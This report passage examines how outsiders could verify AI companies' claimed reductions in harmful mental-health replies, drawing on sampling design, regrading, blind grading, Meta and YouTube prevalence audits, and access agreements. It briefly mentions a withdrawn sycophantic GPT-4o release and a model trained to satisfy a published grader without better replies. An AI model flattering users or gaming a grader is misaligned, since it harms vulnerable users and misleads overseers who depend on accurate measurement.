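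The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that reviews disturbing ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with them. Such a team can't measure how common these cases are by counting the ones it confirms. If it can read 500 conversations a day, it will confirm about the same number whether 5,000 or 50,000 are waiting. It could estimate the number of cases in the queue by reading a random sample, but then some of the most urgent conversations would have to wait.

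OpenAI also has people read users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to help improve its models, according to leaked documents in Cox (2026), *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Human review of real conversations is therefore possible in practice, though reading prompts to improve a model is different from grading a random sample for failures.

Complaints from users are a weaker source. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sent OpenAI reports of 20 harmful replies and got no response to 19 of them. OpenAI may have read those reports without answering, but Brooks's experience suggests that even a detailed account of psychological harm might not reach anyone who would record it as psychological harm.

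### Model changes and users' lives

No published study appears to show that a particular model release changed how many users came to harm. The nearest evidence comes from 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed. Of these, 86 gave a month for when the harm began, and most of those months fell between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that it later withdrew, and also let ChatGPT draw on earlier chats.

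The timing fits the idea that these changes caused harm, but it also fits other explanations. Morrin and colleagues point out that chatbot use was growing. The Human Line Project began collecting the accounts in August 2025, when people would have best remembered harm from the previous few months. Cases that began near the end of the collection period, in early 2026, may not yet have been recognised. The last two effects alone could produce a peak in mid-2025.

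The sycophantic version was in use for only a few days, so it can hardly explain six months of cases by itself. Any harm it caused should have begun within a narrow period, which could have made it a useful natural experiment. The accounts are too imprecise to test this because they give only the month. Hospital records could date admissions to the day, but a researcher would also need to know which patients had been using ChatGPT that week and which model had answered them.

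## What independent verification would require

To verify a claimed reduction in failures, an outsider needs some access to the conversations, which are on the company's servers. The amount of access needed depends on whether the outsider is checking the company's arithmetic, its grading of the conversations or its sample.

### Arithmetic, grades and samples

The simplest check is to recompute the percentage from the company's own labels. This catches programming errors, lost data and copying mistakes, like the one Williams and colleagues found in their rate of fabricated facts. It can't catch an incorrect label, because it treats every label as correct.

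In a regrade, the auditor's own clinicians label the replies the company sampled. This shows whether the company's grader was too lenient, or missed more of the new model's failures than the old one's. Regrading can't find failures that the detector missed, or that occurred in traffic the company left out, because those conversations aren't in the company's sample. Finding them requires a new sample.

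Suppose a company grades 1,000 flagged replies from each model and reports that failures fell by 65%. An auditor regrades them and finds 10 more failures by the old model and 25 more by the new one. The auditor then draws a new sample from the same amount of traffic and finds the same number of failures among flagged replies, plus 50 from each model in conversations the detector never flagged.

| Check | Old model's failures | New model's failures | Reduction |
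|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing from the company's labels | 100 | 35 | 65% |
| Regrading the same replies | 110 | 60 | 45% |
| Drawing a new sample | 160 | 110 | 31% |

The company's arithmetic is correct, but the reduction in failures is less than half of what it reported. Even a new sample can't show whether the reduction came from a better model or from a change in who is using it.

### Prevalence audits at Meta and YouTube

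Social media companies have published rates of harmful content for years. Meta samples views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate the share that show content breaking its rules. At least two people label each sampled view, and a third settles disagreements, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022). In an opinion included in that document, the accounting firm EY examined the figures for the last quarter of 2021 and found them "fairly stated, in all material respects".

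Sarang, a Meta manager, explains in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY inspected records, repeated calculations and questioned staff. But EY gave no opinion on how Meta labels content, so it checked only the calculations and the procedures around them. Meta itself also calculates each figure at least twice, using separate programs, and investigates differences above 0.1%, according to the assessment's scope document (Meta, 2022).

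Changes in labelling can have a much larger effect. In late 2025, the measured share of Instagram views showing nudity rose by about half, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to changes in how Meta trained its reviewers and organised their work. The opposite change in labelling would have looked like a 35% reduction.

Meta also announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. In the first half of 2026, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If AI tools had also begun to label the samples, the new way of measuring could explain part of the fall. Labelling an older sample with the same tools would show how much.

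Meta's figures are also too coarse for some rare problems. For suicide and self-injury, the 2021 figure is "at most 0.05%" of views on each platform. A 65% reduction, from 0.04% to 0.014%, would leave the published figure unchanged.

YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. A classifier scores videos for risk, and YouTube then samples views from five groups, four defined by score and one for videos without a score. An MIT statistician reviewed the method in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) and judged it statistically sound. In Barnett's illustration, based on YouTube's practice, the lowest-risk group accounts for 80% of views and gets about half of a daily sample of 4,000. If the true rate is 0.2%, one day's estimate has a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random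 sample of the same size.

Barnett had no access to YouTube's data or code and didn't assess the quality of the reviewers' work. Google commissioned and paid for Barnett's review. The review is good evidence that the method would work if YouTube followed it and labelled videos accurately, but it doesn't verify any particular result. When YouTube introduced the rate in 2021, NZ Herald pointed out that it could fall simply because YouTube judged fewer videos to be violations.

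YouTube publishes a lower and upper bound for its rate each quarter. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the rate fell from 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% at the end of 2024, from which readers can calculate a reduction of about 86 to 89%. But the rate halved between two quarters of 2021, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%, and readers can't tell from the bounds whether people saw fewer bad videos or YouTube changed how it counted them.

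### Fixing what counts as a failure

To verify a 65% reduction, the company and the auditor need to agree on a written definition of failure before seeing any results. The definition has to specify whether general information about self-harm counts as a failure, how to grade a reply that offers both a hotline and a farewell note, and whether to count replies, conversations or users.

The definition of a risky conversation matters just as much. epocrates describes an analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations that tried several definitions of a mental-health conversation. A conservative definition, which required a real person seeking help with a psychological problem, gave 0.21%, and the analysis concluded that the result depends almost entirely on the definition used. AI companies have no shared definition that a verifier could adopt. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz,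 2026), a guide for a workshop with companies and clinicians, says the points on which the industry lacks agreement include how to recognise suicidal thoughts and how an assistant should respond. It also notes that a person can move towards crisis and back within one conversation, so the definition must specify the message at which the risk begins.

The definition must then stay the same for both models. YouTube's rate rose slightly in 2025 because the company adopted a stricter policy on online gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

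The company also needs to freeze the detector and grader, keeping the exact model versions as well as the instructions. If it improves the grader halfway through, it has to regrade the old replies. A frozen grader can still be less accurate on the new model's replies than on the old one's, so people need to check a sample from each.

### A sample the company can't choose

The company should list the traffic the auditor can sample from, the traffic it has excluded, and each excluded group's share of the total. Where its privacy terms allow, it could also run the detector on the excluded traffic and report the number of flags. This would show, without anyone reading the conversations, whether risky ones are concentrated there.

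The auditor should control the random draw. For example, the company could number every eligible conversation and publish a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that changes if anyone alters the list. The auditor would then announce a random number, and a fixed formula would turn it into a selection. The company couldn't remove embarrassing conversations after learning which ones the auditor will read. It could still leave them off the list at the start, so the auditor should compare the list's length with other records, such as server logs.

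The sample must include conversations that the detector didn't flag, and it must be drawn while the old model's conversations still exist. Companies don't keep all conversations indefinitely, so an auditor who arrives a year after an update may find nothing left to sample. To check a claim made in October 2025, an auditor might have to regrade any replies OpenAI saved or run the August model again on old prompts.

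### Blind grading and a fair comparison

Graders should see old and new replies mixed together, without dates or model names. They may still recognise a new model's style, for example if it always introduces a hotline with the same sentence. Asking them to guess which model wrote each reply would show how well the blinding worked. If they guess right 90% of the time, their expectations could have influenced their grades.

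A randomised rollout, with both models in use during the same weeks, would keep outside events from distorting the comparison. In September 2026, for example, California enacted child-safety bills that include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). If shorter sessions reduce the number of delusional conversations, a before-and-after comparison would make a model released as the limits take effect look safer than it is.

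The auditor should register the analysis plan in advance, including the main measure, the sample size and the result that would count as confirmation. If the claimed reduction is 65%, a confidence interval from 20% to 85% would contain it, but would also be consistent with a reduction less than a third as large. A stricter plan might require the whole interval to lie above 45%. The published results should include the number of conversations sampled, the number of failures, any sampling weights, both absolute failure rates and a confidence interval for the reduction.

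No AI company appears to have let an outsider do all of this to check a claimed reduction in failures. The table shows how close anyone has come to meeting each requirement.

| Requirement | Closest example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Written definition | Transluce published its rubrics | They cover simulated conversations |
| Frozen detector and grader | Williams and colleagues fixed their grader's instructions before seeing GPT-5.4's results | OpenAI's own team ran the study |
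| Sampling frame with exclusions | Meta says its samples cover the parts of its platforms with over 90% of views | Meta doesn't estimate prevalence in the rest |
| Auditor's random draw, including unflagged items | YouTube samples many low-risk views, according to Barnett | YouTube draws the sample itself |
| Mixed replies, graded blind | Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists didn't know which model wrote each reply | The researchers wrote the prompts |
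| Concurrent or randomised comparison | OpenAI ran A/B tests of sycophancy | OpenAI didn't describe how it assigned users |
| Registered analysis plan | Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and tests | They were testing a forecasting method |
| Counts, absolute rates and intervals | Google gives bounds on YouTube's rate every quarter | It gives no counts of sampled or violating views |

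### The workload

In the earlier example, the old model fails in 10% of its replies to risky messages. Measuring a 65% reduction takes about 850 such replies from each model, out of 1.7 million messages per model. A detector that flags 1% of messages would pass on 17,000 per model and should catch nearly all the risky ones. The table gives the rough workload for both models combined, using assumed times for each task.

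| Task | Items | Time per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained readers decide which flagged messages are risky | 34,000 | 1 minute | 567 hours |
| Three clinicians grade each reply to a risky message | 1,700 | 5 minutes each | 425 hours |
| Trained readers check random unflagged messages | 10,000 | 1 minute | 167 hours |

The work would take about 1,160 hours, or 15 people working full time for two weeks. It would cost about $174,000 at $150 an hour. At 4,000 items a day, YouTube's reviewers would get through the same number in 11 days. If the old model fails in only 1% of its replies to risky messages, the work would be roughly ten times greater.

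Checking the 10,000 unflagged messages would reveal a badly broken detector, but not a modest number of missed failures. Even if the 5,000 from one model contain no failures, there could still be up to about 1,000 among all of that model's unflagged messages, far more than the 85 or so the auditor would expect to find among the old model's flagged ones. Lowering that upper limit to a tenth of 85 would require checking about 600,000 unflagged messages per model.

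A second detector, built separately, is a cheaper option. Suppose the first finds 800 risky messages, the second finds 700, and 630 are on both lists. The second has found 79% of the first one's messages. If it finds the same share of all risky messages, there are about 890 in total, and both detectors missed about 20 of them. This assumes the detectors make independent mistakes. If both miss the same subtle hints, the true number is higher.

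### Transluce's agreements

Transluce signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for its 2026 mental-health evaluation and published a template of the agreements. It also published a disclosure, following the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, of how the conditions of its work might have affected its independence, access and transparency.

Transluce could test all three companies' apps and received patterns from ChatGPT and Claude traffic, but it did not see the conversations themselves, so it couldn't regrade real replies, choose its own sample of them or calculate a failure rate in live traffic.

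Publishing the template lets other evaluators ask for the same terms and lets readers look for clauses that would let a company block a finding. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every evaluation report disclose the evaluators' level of access, pay and conflicts of interest, and how they were selected.

### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic let outsiders study real conversations more directly. In a 2026 pilot, research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the non-profit METR wrote their own questions, and Claude answered them for each of about 250,000 conversations per group. The researchers received only categories and counts, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). None of the three projects was designed to check a safety claim.

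Anthropic drew the samples and kept the right to review the research for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules. Otherwise, the researchers could publish results that Anthropic disliked. These terms are fairly good, but "confidential information" is broad, and a company might try to claim that it covers an embarrassing failure rate. An audit agreement should therefore state in advance that the auditor may publish the rate.

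Anthropic also removed or edited 2 to 3% of the categories in each study, covering about 3 to 4% of the conversations, and told the researchers which ones and why. Anthropic says it did this only to descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, except for one Oxford question it dropped because the wording had probably produced misleading answers. These removals matter little for most research, but 4% of conversations could contain every case of a failure that happens once in 10,000 conversations. The problem would be worst in an audit of jailbreaks, because Anthropic would be most likely to remove those conversations.

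The pilot also showed how hard it is to find mistakes when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, whose conversations are public. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use. An audit of failure rates can't rely entirely on a system that hides the conversations, because it also has to check whether the automated grades are accurate.

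### Privacy

People who tell an assistant about suicidal thoughts may never have told anyone else. Even with their names removed, a job, a town and a recent divorce can together identify someone. Saltz and Leibowicz say the industry hasn't resolved how to report on such conversations while protecting users' privacy. They also say that legal worries and competition limit what companies share with one another.

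One option is for outside clinicians to read conversations on the company's machines, after software has removed identifying details, and take away only the grades they assign. Some people would still have to read private conversations, but companies already have staff or contractors who do this for other purposes. Asking users for permission would be more respectful but, as in the study of Ash, would make the sample less representative.

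Releasing only aggregates protects users after their conversations have been read. Before Anthropic published data from its pilot, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from it. They failed, but they linked one category to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a category.

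Reporting only on groups of at least 20 users would make the data safer but less useful for studying rare failures. At GPT-5's rate of bad self-harm replies, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 14, and the minimum would exclude all of them. The auditor could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance to publish a single total for each model. A total such as "14 failures in 250,000 replies" gives no details about anyone's life, so it needs much less protection than a written description of the conversations.

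### Gaming and secret tests

If an auditor publishes its grader, a company can train its next model to satisfy that grader without improving the model's replies. But if the auditor keeps the grader secret, the company and the public can't check whether it is fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition of failure but keep the test conversations and the grader's exact instructions private until the audit is over.

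Keeping a test secret is difficult when it has to run on the company's computers. Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" evaluation that addresses this problem. The company's model runs on the evaluator's prompts inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer system that hides the prompts from the company and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the evaluator.

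A similar enclave could hold an auditor's grader and a company's user conversations, and release only the number of failures. It would keep the grader secret and the conversations private, but the auditor would again have no way to find the grader's mistakes by reading the replies. Clinicians would still need to check a sample by hand.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks for leniency. Meta chose EY, and Google paid Barnett. Google DeepMind has also paid outside testers to examine its models before release. The testers chose their own methods, but Google DeepMind's staff rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

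AVERI, a non-profit that took part in the double-blind pilot, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that it accepts API credits from several of these companies. Refusing cash removes most of the conflict of interest but leaves AVERI dependent on other donors. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, start a common fund that AI companies would pay into. This would weaken the link between an auditor and any one company, but the industry would still be selecting its own auditors if the association chose them.

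### What the law requires

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. ChatGPT can fall under that definition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *CA SB243*, requires companies to report each year, from 1 July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. Companies must also describe their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts and use evidence-based methods to measure such thoughts, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. The state will publish data from the reports.

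The number of referrals is a poor measure of the failure rate. If an assistant used to miss 10% of 1,000 people in crisis and now misses 3.5%, missed referrals have fallen by 65%, but referrals have risen only 7%, from 900 to 965. A small drop in the number of people in crisis would hide the improvement. More false alarms from the detector would raise the number of referrals even if the assistant missed just as many people in crisis.

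An earlier version of the bill, summarised in the California Legislature's *SB 243*, would have required regular audits by an independent third party. It would also have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. The committee's summary of the law as enacted doesn't mention audits.

The EU's Digital Services Act has stronger requirements for very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). They must pay for an independent audit every year. Approved researchers can also request internal data to study systemic risks, which include serious harm to people's mental well-being. An auditor could examine a company's claim to have reduced failures if the company presented the reduction as a way of lowering such a risk, and a researcher could request the data behind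 the claim.

These duties apply only to services that the European Commission has designated. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation. But a designation that covered only search might not apply to a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT never searches the web.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers from 2028. The audits are likely to focus on whether developers follow their published safety frameworks, which mostly concern catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. They would probably cover a developer's claim to have reduced bad mental-health replies only if the developer had made that reduction part of its framework.

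None of the three laws explicitly requires anyone to verify a published reduction in failures. The European law comes closest, because it gives researchers a legal means of obtaining the underlying data.

### Conversations handed over in court

Courts can force a company to share conversations that it would not release voluntarily. In November 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to the New York Times and other publishers that were suing it over copyright. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

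The 20 million conversations are a random sample, so they are much better suited to measuring rates than donated transcripts. At GPT-5's rate of bad self-harm replies, a set of one reply from each conversation would contain about 1,100 failures. But the conversations date from December 2022 to November 2024, before GPT-5 existed, so they can't show how the August and October 2025 models differed. The publishers' lawyers and experts can also use them only for the copyright lawsuit.

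Lawsuits over suicides are more relevant, but they usually produce only the records of the person who died, which can't give a failure rate. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation of the law injures them, so there may be more of these cases. A family could ask the court for a random sample of crisis conversations from before and after a safety update, arguing that it would show what the company knew about its failures. The judge would have to weigh that request against the privacy of people not involved in the case, and could only order the company to hand over conversations it still had.
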